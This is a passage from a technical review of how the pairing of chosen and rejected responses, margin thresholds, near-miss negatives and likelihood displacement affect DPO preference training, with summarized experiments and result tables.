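which always lies between −1 and 1. For a = −1.0 and b = −1.5, it is 0.2. The loss is the squared shortfall from a threshold ξ, and it almost vanishes once the margin exceeds ξ. Since there is no reference model, pairs do not all start at zero. In each of the four datasets the median starting margin is about zero, so the untrained model favours the rejected response in roughly half the pairs.

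Fan and colleagues set ξ at a percentile of these starting margins: the 95th for datasets that a stronger reward model had labelled, which they call low-gap, and the 99.9th for the others. ξ-DPO beat SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 2 to 3 points in all four set-ups. The wrong threshold was costly:

| Dataset | ξ at 95th percentile | ξ at 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, low-gap | 57.5% | 19.2% |
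| Mistral, high-gap | 29.3% | 33.2% |

With the higher threshold, the Llama model began to repeat itself and scored below the 24.0% it had before preference training. This is good evidence that demanding too large a margin can damage a model. The Mistral result shows that too low a threshold can also hurt, so anyone using a cap still has to choose a suitable margin.

Letting pairs' reward margins exceed the threshold also helps. When Fan and colleagues removed the part of the loss that leaves these pairs nearly unchanged, training pulled their margins back down and the low-gap Llama model's win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%. IPO's loss pulls margins back in the same way, but its target and starting point differ, so the two can't be compared directly.

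### Margins from comparisons of preferences

Instead of giving every pair the same target, a developer can ask which of two preferences is stronger. If a labeller thinks that A beats B by more than C beats D, the margin between A and B should be at least as large as the one between C and D. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, add this requirement to DPO with the loss

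−log σ(m_strong − m_weak),

treating m_weak as a fixed number during each update. In their first version, unbounded margins made the loss fluctuate and sometimes explode. They therefore limited m_weak to a fixed range and calculated it with a slowly changing copy of the model.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, with strength comparisons derived from that dataset's existing scores. The table shows win rates against ordinary DPO, as judged by a larger reward model, and the correlation between learned margins and differences in UltraFeedback score.

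| Method | Win rate | Correlation | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | – | 0.29 | 71.2% |
| Fixed target margin of 1 | 54.9% | 0.29 | 71.2% |
| Score difference as target | 61.3% | 0.34 | 71.9% |
| Learned margins, random comparisons | 62.4% | 0.36 | 71.1% |
| Learned margins, equal coverage | 57.8% | 0.24 | 80.0% |

Random comparisons put strong preferences in the trained position more often, while equal coverage puts every preference there the same number of times. Equal coverage classified weak preferences much more accurately than random comparisons did, but it classified strong ones less accurately and produced worse answers. Its accuracy gain may not come from the strength labels, because accuracy rose slightly when the researchers replaced them with random ones.

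The result with random comparisons is more useful for understanding the stretching problem. It suggests that large margins can help when stronger preferences get larger ones, whereas IPO aims for the same margin on every pair. Learned margins had only a small advantage over using score differences directly in this test. The advantage was larger, 62.2% to 56.9%, when GPT-4.1 compared preferences drawn from a sample of 5,000 pairs, so learned margins may be most useful when data are scarce.

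### Little direct evidence on calibration

None of these experiments trains otherwise identical reward models on wide-gap and close pairs and then compares their calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reduces expected calibration error on RewardBench from 26.7% for its baseline to 5.2%, but it does so by changing the type of reward model and its training, not the difficulty of the pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures the calibration of existing Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2 but does not isolate the effect of easy training pairs.

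*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) comes closer, because it studies models that start with accurate probabilities for the outcomes of events. Bradley-Terry training can make those probabilities less accurate. But the cause it studies is the mismatch between winning comparisons and being a likely outcome, which can arise without a surplus of easy pairs.

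A direct test would need several independent labels for each held-out pair, or many similar pairs grouped, because a single label cannot show whether a response should win 62% or 99% of the time.

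## Experiments that vary how bad the rejected response is

Even without measuring calibration, researchers can train models to test whether pairs with a wide quality gap produce better ones. They usually keep the chosen response fixed, vary the quality of the rejected response, and compare the trained models. Two large experiments seem to disagree. One found that the worst response in a large candidate pool is a poor choice for the rejected response, and the other found that the rejected response's quality hardly matters.

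### Twenty-one pairings from 200 samples

*Finding the Sweet Spot* first tested the standard rule of pairing the best response with the worst. It used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, sampled 5 to 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and ran DPO on one pair per prompt. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and, in a later run, 42.0% with 400. It fell even though a larger pool supplies a better chosen response as well as a worse rejected one.

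To see whether the high-reward or low-reward responses were responsible, they drew 200 samples per prompt and trained each of the four models on each of the 21 pairings of their seven reward positions. In most cases, the best pairing had a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean reward and a rejected response two standard deviations below it. With this pairing, the instruction-tuned Llama model scored 48.2%, about 3 points more than with the best and worst of 5 samples and 5 points more than with the best and worst of 200. When the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response was one above it, the model scored only 34.6%, still higher than its 23.8% before training.

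The researchers repeated some of the pairings with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives the length-controlled win rates.

| Position of the rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above | 28.4% | – |

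When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, a rejected response anywhere from two standard deviations below the mean up to the mean works almost equally well, although the paper calls the position two standard deviations below crucial. The win rate falls sharply only when the rejected response is the lowest-scoring in the pool or scores well above average.

The size of the gap between the two responses can't explain this pattern. On a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 400 samples lie about 3 standard deviations from the mean on average. Pairing the highest response with one 2 standard deviations below the mean therefore gives a gap of about 5 standard deviations, and so does pairing the lowest response with one 2 standard deviations above the mean. The first pairing has a win rate of 49.1%, and the second has a win rate of 39.4%.

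Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. With 200 samples, the researchers also tried rejected responses 3 and 4 standard deviations below the mean. Few pools of that size contain anything so low, so the nearest response is usually the lowest one again. The three models trained on these nearly identical datasets scored 43.1%, 43.6% and 44.1%. Results vary more between implementations. The SimPO paper reported 48.2% for DPO on the best and worst of five samples, while the researchers got 45.2% with the same recipe. That difference is as large as their 3-point gain, but the drop from 49.1% to 42.0% is larger and comes from a single set-up.

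The paper recommends using the highest-scoring of all n samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. It treats the lowest of five as a stand-in for the position two standard deviations below the mean. On a bell curve, however, the lowest of five is only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average, and it is two or more below only about 11% of the time. The method still works, as the table would suggest. Win rates rose for all four models as n grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama model after 100.

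These results don't rule out pairing the best response with the worst in small pools. In the eight-response pool from the first section, most responses are bad, so the mean is low and the worst response is only 0.7 standard deviations below it. That pool has no outlier to avoid, and any of its six bad responses might work about equally well as the rejected response.

### Why the two extremes do badly

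Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss the researchers tracked, but not the best model. The researchers suspect overfitting. They argue from extreme-value theory that the expected difference between the highest and lowest of n scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, so the logistic loss of that difference approaches zero and leaves the model little to learn.

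This argument puts the reward model's scores into the loss, but DPO's loss depends on the learned margin, so it can vanish only after the model has learned the pair. A pair with a very bad rejected response may be easy to learn because that response has a glaring fault, such as breaking off halfway or repeating itself. The model could then reduce the loss by avoiding a fault it rarely commits. Reading the lowest-scoring responses would test this guess.

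At the other extreme, when the highest-scoring response was paired with one scoring 2 standard deviations above the mean, the loss hardly fell. Statistical theory favours this kind of comparison for finding the best response, so its poor result in training needs an explanation. One possibility is that some labels are wrong. The reward model overrates some responses, so the highest of several hundred scores is partly luck, and the rejected response may actually be better.

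The other possibility is that DPO pushes the model in an unhelpful direction even when the label is right. If response quality follows a bell curve, a rejected response 2 standard deviations above the mean is better than about 98% of what the model writes. Making it less likely relative to a slightly better response does little to discourage those worse responses. The most useful comparison for picking a winner can therefore be a poor choice for training.

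### When the chosen response does most of the work

Pan and colleagues reach a different emphasis, starting from a theorem about what DPO learns. Write w(y) for the probability that response y appears as the chosen response to a prompt and l(y) for the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two are independent draws, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss gives y a probability proportional to

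π₀(y) · (w(y) / l(y))^(1/β),

where π₀ is the reference model. The result doesn't require labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become, while two sets of rejected responses can lead to similar models if they differ only in kinds of response that are rarely chosen.

The formula also shows when rejected responses do matter. In this invented example, β is 1 and there are three kinds of response.

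| | Good | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chosen responses | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Rejected responses, set A | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Rejected responses, set B | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Model trained with set A | 87% | 12% | under 1% |
| Model trained with set B | 58% | 42% | under 1% |

Set B has worse rejected responses and produces a worse model because it contains too few mediocre responses for training to discourage them. With β at 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, and training to the optimum on either set would almost eliminate mediocre responses. But DPO runs often stop after one pass through the data, so the difference between the sets could still matter.

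To test how much chosen responses matter, Pan and colleagues gave each prompt five responses of different quality, ranked by a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of these responses and averaged three runs of each. Before DPO, the Llama model's length-controlled win rate was 12.7%.

| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
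|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 3 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by up to 11. The worst rejected response gave the highest win rate on both datasets, the opposite of what happened with large pools in *Finding the Sweet Spot*.

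A second set of UltraFeedback experiments more carefully separated the quality of the chosen response from the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The Skywork model assigned the scores, and arrows show the change between two training sets.

| Change | Average chosen score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen, large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3% → 33.0% |
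| Better chosen, small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3% → 28.4% |
| Wider gap, same chosen | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6% → 33.0% |
| Wider gap, same chosen | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4% → 29.2% |

Improving the chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points, while widening the gap alone added 1.4 and 0.8. In the first two rows, the rejected responses also had to improve to keep the gap steady, so those gains can't be attributed entirely to the chosen responses. In the last two rows, only the rejected responses changed, by 1.6 and 3.2 points of score, and this had little effect. Another comparison in the paper found that wider gaps added 3.0 to 4.6 points, but it is less reliable because the sets with wider gaps also had better chosen responses.

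Results were similar on GSM8K, a school mathematics test scored without an AI judge. Improving the chosen responses raised accuracy by 0.7 and 2.8 points, while widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses alone lowered it by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Pan and colleagues also show that DPO nearly reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses when those responses are fixed and the rejected ones are freshly sampled from the model being trained. Because probabilities add up to one, the gradient of a sample's log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. The rejected responses therefore have almost no effect on the average gradient while all pairs have about the same weight. In the experiment, this form of DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback, and fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8%.

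The cancellation depends on the rejected responses being random samples, and the worst responses in a pool are not. The result therefore doesn't show that the rejected response has no effect when training on best-against-worst pairs.

### Whether the two experiments conflict

Over most of the range, improving the chosen response helped in both experiments, and moderate changes to the rejected response made only a small difference. Pan and colleagues took their worst response from five samples, so they did not test the outliers that appear among hundreds.

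The experiments disagree about how much it hurts to pair top-ranked responses with each other. On UltraFeedback, pairing the best response with the second-best instead of the worst lowered the score by 3 points. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, moving the rejected response from 2 standard deviations below the mean to 2 above lowered the score by 21 points.

A likely reason is that the responses came from different sources. Pan and colleagues used existing responses by other models, and imitating the best of these alone raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, which left little for the rejected response to add. The models in *Finding the Sweet Spot* were trained on their own responses, which they could already produce, so more of the improvement probably had to come from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

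Another result from Pan and colleagues fits this explanation. When they mixed in 10% of data whose rejected responses came from the model being trained, the UltraFeedback win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger change than they got by making the rejected response better or worse. With poor chosen responses, the same mixture added only 2 points. *Finding the Sweet Spot* is a closer test of the case where all candidates are sampled from one weak model.

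### Raising the required gap

Developers can also set a minimum gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses and discard every pair below it. In 2024, Tsai and colleagues tested this with Direct Nash Optimization, a form of iterative DPO that adds a stronger model's response to each candidate pool. GPT-4o supplied that response and rated the whole pool from 0 to 6. A chosen response normally needed a rating of at least 5, and the researchers varied the minimum gap.

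| Minimum gap | Pairs selected | Average rating, chosen | Average rating, rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Although the rejected responses became much worse while the chosen ones hardly changed, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o stayed within 2.4 points. The model scored 31.7% before training. This seems to confirm that how bad the rejected response is doesn't matter.

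But the number of pairs also fell by a factor of 82, and each round of training passed through its pairs only once. At the batch size of 32, 1,815 pairs give fewer than 60 updates, compared with thousands for the largest set. The model may have learned more per pair from very bad rejected responses, but the smaller dataset cancelled the benefit. Or most of the 148,764 pairs may have been redundant, so any 1,815 would have done as well. Training on 1,815 random pairs from the largest set would help distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't do this.

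The mix of pairs also changed, with GPT-4o's own response chosen in about 30% of pairs at the two smallest gaps and 35% to 38% at the others. Each setting had only one training run, and the standard error of the uncorrected win rate was up to 1.9 points. The sweep could not have reliably ranked the five settings even if the dataset size had stayed the same.

A separate ablation supports the emphasis on chosen responses. Removing GPT-4o's responses from the pools lowered the length-controlled win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%. But the win rate without length control fell by only 0.9 points. GPT-4o was also the benchmark judge, so part of the drop may reflect its preference for answers similar to its own.

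Other experiments on rejected responses have related weaknesses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* and Pan and colleagues also measured chat quality with an AI judge, on models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both used reward models to classify responses as good or bad and to select training pairs. If a reward model overrates long or confident answers, that error affects both the choice of "best" responses and the measured gaps. *Finding the Sweet Spot* partly checked this by repeating its final recipe with a Skywork reward model, and the win rate again rose with more samples before levelling off, but it did not repeat the 21 pairings.

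### The case for selecting wide gaps

Wide-gap pairs may help because their labels are more reliable. *Less is More* models this by adding a random error to the reward difference behind each label. Suppose the true difference is 1 and the error is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The labeller then acts as if the difference were 3 or −1, and prefers the better response 95% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, an average of 61%. A reward model fitted to these labels would learn a difference of only 0.45, an effect the paper calls parameter shrinkage.

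Keeping only pairs that appear to have a wide gap selects cases where the error exaggerated the difference. In the example, keeping the pairs with an apparent difference of 3 would teach the model a difference of 3. This overestimate can offset the shrinkage, but the two errors need not be the same size. The paper warns that training on easily separated pairs needs regularization or early stopping.

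The researchers also looked at best-against-worst pairs chosen by one strong reward model and found that another model with similar benchmark accuracy considered some of them ambiguous. Their selection method, BeeS, therefore combines an outside reward model's gap with the learned margin from a small model trained by DPO on a sample of the data. It converts each to a probability p that the label is right and calculates

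∏p / (∏p + ∏(1 − p)),

where ∏ means the product over the sources. Two sources at 80% give 94%, while one at 90% and another at 20% give only 69%. The formula treats the sources' errors as independent.

Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest combined probability raised AlpacaEval 2 results by 3 to 8 points over training on the full dataset. In iterative DPO, keeping 25% of the new pairs raised results by about 3 points. This is good evidence that many pairs in existing datasets are unnecessary or harmful.

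BeeS is weaker evidence for making rejected responses worse because it selects which prompts' pairs to keep, whereas the 21-pairing experiment changed the pair within each prompt. Pairs with wide gaps may also have better chosen responses, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, give a different reason to avoid close pairs: very difficult examples can exceed a model's capacity and make training worse. This means that difficulty depends on the model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) likewise criticizes selection methods that treat quality as a property of the data alone, and proposes scores that depend on the model being trained. A fixed minimum gap may therefore suit one model but not another, even on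 the same pairs.

### Dividing the gap by the distance

Two responses with a wide quality gap often differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality. *DCRM* (distance-calibrated reward margin) measures how much of the total difference is useful:

(σ(g) − ½) / (e + p + 1).

Here g is the gap in reward-model scores, e is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair with a smaller gap can score higher if its responses are closer together. For example, a pair with g = 0.03 and a total distance of 250 scores about 20% higher than one with g = 0.04 and a distance of 400.

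Across models trained on different datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in length-controlled win rate. The gap alone correlated at 0.43, and the two distances at −0.51 and −0.55. Models therefore tended to improve more when trained on datasets with more similar responses, although the datasets also differed in who wrote the responses.

A more controlled test compared choosing a pair by DCRM with choosing the best and worst responses from the same five samples. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, choosing by DCRM reduced the average gap by 15% and the average number of edits by 18%, and the win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate barely changed, from 22.36% to 22.41%, perhaps because that model's responses were already similar.

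The gap is still essential. Dropping it from the formula and choosing the most similar responses reduced Llama-2-7B's win rate to 14.8%, only slightly above the 12.6% it had before training. Dropping only the edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. The evidence for dividing by distance is therefore modest, but it suggests why training on the lowest-scoring of hundreds of samples might produce a worse model. A worse response may also differ from the preferred one in more irrelevant ways.

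### Improving the prompt

Sometimes most responses are bad because the prompt is unclear. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality and sampled responses to each from Llama-3-8B. Better prompts raised the scores of both the worst and the best responses in the pool. The researchers argue that raising the worst response's score should help because a model quickly learns to avoid trivially bad responses, after which pairs that contain them have little weight in training.

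One method samples two responses to each prompt and scores them. If the lower score is below a threshold, GPT-4o criticizes and rewrites the prompt, and the model answers again, for up to three rounds. With DPO on 32,000 prompts, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 11.9% to 18.8% and Mistral-7B's from 13.0% to 14.6%. Filtering the original data by reward instead of rewriting prompts lowered Llama's win rate to 9.0%. Discarding prompts with bad responses can therefore lower the win rate, at least when nothing replaces them.

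The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected response's quality, because rewriting the prompts improved both responses and sometimes changed the task. Human reviewers judged that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original intent. The gain also shrank when one reward model selected the prompts and another labelled the pairs, with Llama-3-8B's win rate rising only from 11.7% to 13.9%. Part of the larger gain may have come from using the same reward model for both jobs, although the second model may also have given less accurate labels. To isolate that effect, Lee and colleagues would have to keep the chosen responses to the original prompts and replace only the rejected ones.

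## Experiments with near-miss rejected responses

A near-miss rejected response is wrong but looks almost right, like a program that fails on a single input. A model can learn to recognize very bad rejected responses by a crude feature such as length or format, a problem that near misses avoid. The case for using near misses comes mostly from search, where developers have trained on them for years.

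### Hard negatives in search

Many search systems use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that related texts lie close together. It is trained on queries, each paired with a passage that answers it (the positive) and passages that don't (the negatives). A random negative is usually about another subject, so the model can reject it by topic alone. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) defines a hard negative as a passage that appears relevant but is not.

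*Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes two ways of finding hard negatives. Early systems took the top results of BM25, a keyword-matching method. This search has to run only once, but it favours passages that share exact words with the query. A later method, ANCE, takes the top results of the embedding model being trained and refreshes them during training.

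In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) measured how much hard negatives contribute to training an embedding model that places a person's opinion near statements the person would agree with. Ordinary models put "it should be legal" very close to "it should be illegal" because the two share nearly all their words. For each opinion, they had GPT-4o write a hard positive, which kept the stance but changed the wording, and a hard negative, which kept the wording but reversed the stance. They also produced easy versions of both and trained the same model on 750 examples of each combination.

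| Training examples | Accuracy on hard test cases | Accuracy on real votes and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hard | 79.9% | 68.5% |
| Only the negative hard | 78.9% | 66.8% |
| Only the positive hard | 74.1% | 66.0% |
| Both sides easy | 71.1% | 64.3% |
| No training | 48.3% | 65.2% |

Training with a hard negative alone adds 7.8 points over easy examples on the hard test cases, and a hard positive alone adds 3.0. On real votes and ratings, the differences are smaller, and training on easy examples makes the model slightly worse.

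The model's similarity score is the sum of a part that reflects stance and a part that reflects wording. With an easy negative, both parts are higher for the right answer, so the model can keep relying on wording. Hard negatives work here because the wording part is higher for the wrong answer, so the model can reduce its loss by giving wording less weight. Blair and colleagues prove that on such examples, any reduction in the original weight on wording, down to and including 0, lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. They stopped training after only 46 steps because a model trained to convergence would give wording a negative weight and start to score texts higher for being worded differently.

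### Wrong answers that are right

A search for texts similar to the right answer will also find other right answers. In retrieval these are called false negatives, and they are the known risk of the method. *ARHN* (2026) traces them to mining procedures that rank passages by difficulty without checking whether they answer the query. Some of the supposed negatives answer the query more directly than the positive does, and training then pushes apart texts that belong together. For example, the training data for the Turkish search model in *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026) came from documents cut into passages, so a second passage from the right document often ranked near the top and counted as wrong.

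A common way to reduce false negatives is to discard the most suspicious candidates. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) keeps a negative only if its similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. This removes many false negatives, but also some of the hardest true negatives.

Blair and colleagues tested how wrong negatives affect training by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of their training examples. With 10% swapped, accuracy on hard test cases fell from 80.0% to 77.1%. With 30% swapped, it fell to 64.1%, and with half swapped, the model did no better than before training. On real votes and ratings, swapping 30% lowered accuracy by less than one point.

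In preference pairs, the counterpart of a false negative is a rejected response that is better than the chosen one. This risk arises mainly when the two responses are close in quality. Programming and mathematics problems allow a cleaner test of near misses, because a developer can run the program or check the final answer before labeling a response wrong.

### Errors from smaller models

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, ran such a test on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They first trained each student model to imitate 75,752 GPT-4o programs that had passed their tests, then trained it with DPO on 24,248 new prompts. The chosen response was always a new GPT-4o program that passed, and the rejected response was a program that failed at least one unit test. Runs on the same student differed only in the source of the failed programs.

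The researchers tried errors from the original student model and errors the student made after learning to imitate GPT-4o. The latter are the most likely to be near misses, because by then the student already writes much like GPT-4o. The other errors came from smaller Qwen2.5 models, which had not learned from GPT-4o. The table shows the average share of programs that passed when each student made four attempts at 5,000 new problems.

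| Student | Before DPO | Own errors, after imitation | Own errors, original model | Errors from smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6% | 52.7% | 54.6% | 57.4% to 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.2% | 58.2% | 59.6% | 61.6% to 62.6% |
| 32B | 62.9% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 64.7% to 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% to 67.5% |

In all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller source model, DPO on the smaller model's errors worked better than DPO on either kind of the student's own errors. For the two smaller students, DPO on their own errors was worse than no DPO. The smaller models also produced the failed programs using an estimated 0.9% to 50% of the computation that the original student-sized model needed. Using Llama models as the smaller source gave the same ordering on code, so the effect doesn't depend on the two models belonging to the same family.

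The advantage is more in how reliably the students solve problems than in how many they can solve. After DPO on its own post-imitation errors, the 14B student solved 73.7% of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 73.1% to 74.0% after DPO on smaller models' errors. Its average success rate, however, was about four points lower with its own errors. In mathematics the pattern was less regular. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the 72B student scored 91.8% with its own errors and between 91.5% and 92.7% with those of smaller Qwen models.

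To check that the source of the errors was responsible for the difference in success, Cai and colleagues randomly mixed errors from the student-sized model and a one-billion-parameter Llama model for the 14B student. As the Llama model's share rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, average success rose from 59.73% to 61.58%, 62.04%, 62.67% and 63.28%. The first 25% gave about half of the total gain.

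### Gibberish, shuffled code and errors from other problems

These results could mean that DPO only needs a response whose probability it can lower, even a meaningless one. To test this, Cai and colleagues replaced the failed programs with artificial text of the same length. They also tried real failed programs that a smaller model had written for other problems, after renaming the main function and checking that each program still failed. In a further version, they shuffled the code tokens of those programs, which destroyed the syntax and kept only the vocabulary. As a baseline, they trained the student to imitate the chosen programs without any rejected responses.

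| Student | Imitation only | Gibberish | Shuffled code | Wrong problem | Right problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 57.4% | 57.9% | 58.6% | 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 64.5% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 67.5% |

A rejected response has to resemble the task to help much, but it doesn't have to closely resemble the chosen response. Gibberish added almost nothing for three of the four students. When the rejected response was a failed program from a different problem, more than half of the gain over imitation remained, and the 7B student kept all of it. The 7B, 14B and 32B students still did better with gibberish as the rejected response than with their own errors.

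Some of these steps are well under one point and come from single training runs, so the order of neighbouring columns for any one student is unreliable. But gibberish, shuffled code and real code fall in the same order for all four students, which would rarely happen by chance.

The experiment covers only distillation, in which the chosen response comes from a stronger teacher. When a developer samples all candidates from one weak model, the chosen response is also something that the model already writes. In chat, by contrast, Pan and colleagues' model did better when some of the rejected responses were its own. That model had not recently been trained to imitate the source of the chosen responses, so its responses may have differed more from the chosen ones.

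### Why a student's own errors taught it so little

Cai and colleagues illustrate the problem using a program that should return the largest number in a list. One wrong version returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number unless it is negative, in which case it returns zero. The second version is a near miss because it works on any list that contains a positive number.

We can describe each program with two features. The first is 1 if the program picks the largest number and −1 if it picks the smallest. The second is 1 if the program has the faulty floor at zero and 0 if it doesn't. The correct program is then (1, 0), the first wrong program is (−1, 0) and the near miss is (1, 1). DPO pushes the model along the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, which is (2, 0) for the first pair and (0, −1) for the second. Training on the near-miss pair therefore pushes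 the model to avoid the floor but not to pick the largest number.

How useful that lesson is depends on how often the model makes each mistake. Suppose it is right half the time, picks the smallest number 30% of the time and adds the floor 20% of the time. In the paper's linear model of DPO, the first step on the pair that rejects the smallest number improves the success rate six times as much as the first step on the near-miss pair. If the model instead picks the smallest number 5% of the time and adds the floor 45% of the time, the near-miss pair helps about twice as much as the smallest-number pair.

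By this reasoning, a student's own errors should be good rejected responses, because they are the mistakes it makes most often. This can be proved for the first step of training. The cancellation that Pan and colleagues used implies that lowering the probability of a model's own wrong answers to a prompt moves the model, on average, in the same direction as raising the probability of its right ones. The harm more likely comes later, when the model has changed but the rejected responses have not.

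The paper's explanation is that a student's errors are too likely under the reference model. In one test, the researchers sampled eight failed programs per prompt from each source and selected one, favouring either likely or unlikely programs. They kept only prompts for which the selected programs passed the same fraction of tests and had nearly the same length. Favouring unlikely programs produced better students for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

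Likelihood can't explain the larger gap between sources. In the same test, the unlikely errors from the 14B model and the randomly selected errors from the 3B model had the same average log-probability per token, −0.363, but students trained on the 14B model's errors scored 59.9% and those trained on the 3B model's errors scored 62.9%. Some other property of the smaller models' errors must matter, and the paper's measurements of gradients, margins and probabilities during training did not identify it.

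### Likelihood displacement

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response, which it is supposed to raise. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes an extreme form in which the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses go to zero.

The first step of training shows how this can happen. Let g_A be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and g_B the same for the rejected response. DPO moves the parameters along g_A − g_B. For a small step, the changes are proportional to

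- |g_A|² − g_A·g_B for the chosen response's log-probability,
- g_A·g_B − |g_B|² for the rejected response's,
- |g_A − g_B|² for the difference between them.

The difference always grows, so the loss falls. If the two gradients are orthogonal, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. If g_A·g_B exceeds |g_A|², both become less likely. For example, with |g_A|² = 1, |g_B|² = 4 and g_A·g_B = 1.5, the chosen response changes by −0.5 and the rejected one by −2.5. Similar responses tend to have overlapping gradients, so near misses are the pairs most at risk of making the chosen response less likely. Even for similar responses, this can happen at the first step only if the rejected response has the longer gradient, because otherwise g_A·g_B cannot exceed |g_A|².

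The rejected response also tends to gain influence as training continues. *Rethinking DPO* attributes this to the logarithm, whose slope at probability p is 1/p. As the rejected response becomes less likely, the same decrease in its probability lowers the loss by more.

When DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the probability of other responses must rise. *Rethinking DPO* found that it rose for responses unlike those in the training data. In the eight-response pool from the first section, training with DPO on the pair 2.5 against 2.0 could therefore make both good responses rarer and some of the bad ones more common.

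Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2025). According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), they used the model's internal representations to score how similar the two responses in each pair were. Removing the pairs flagged by this score could reduce displacement more than adding an imitation term to the loss did.

Displacement can also build up across pairs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair worked as intended, making the chosen response and others similar in meaning more likely and the rejected response less likely. With many pairs, each update also affected related responses in other pairs. The paper suggests that this interference may be why the chosen responses' probabilities fall.

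It is less certain how much harm displacement does. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the chosen programs became less likely for every source of errors they measured with the 14B student. The table gives the average change in log-probability over 512 fixed prompts and the learned margin it implies at their β of 0.1.

| Source of errors | Chosen | Rejected | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, after imitation | −6.8 | −16.3 | 1.0 |
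| Own, original model | −8.2 | −44.4 | 3.6 |
| 3B model | −10.2 | −63.5 | 5.3 |

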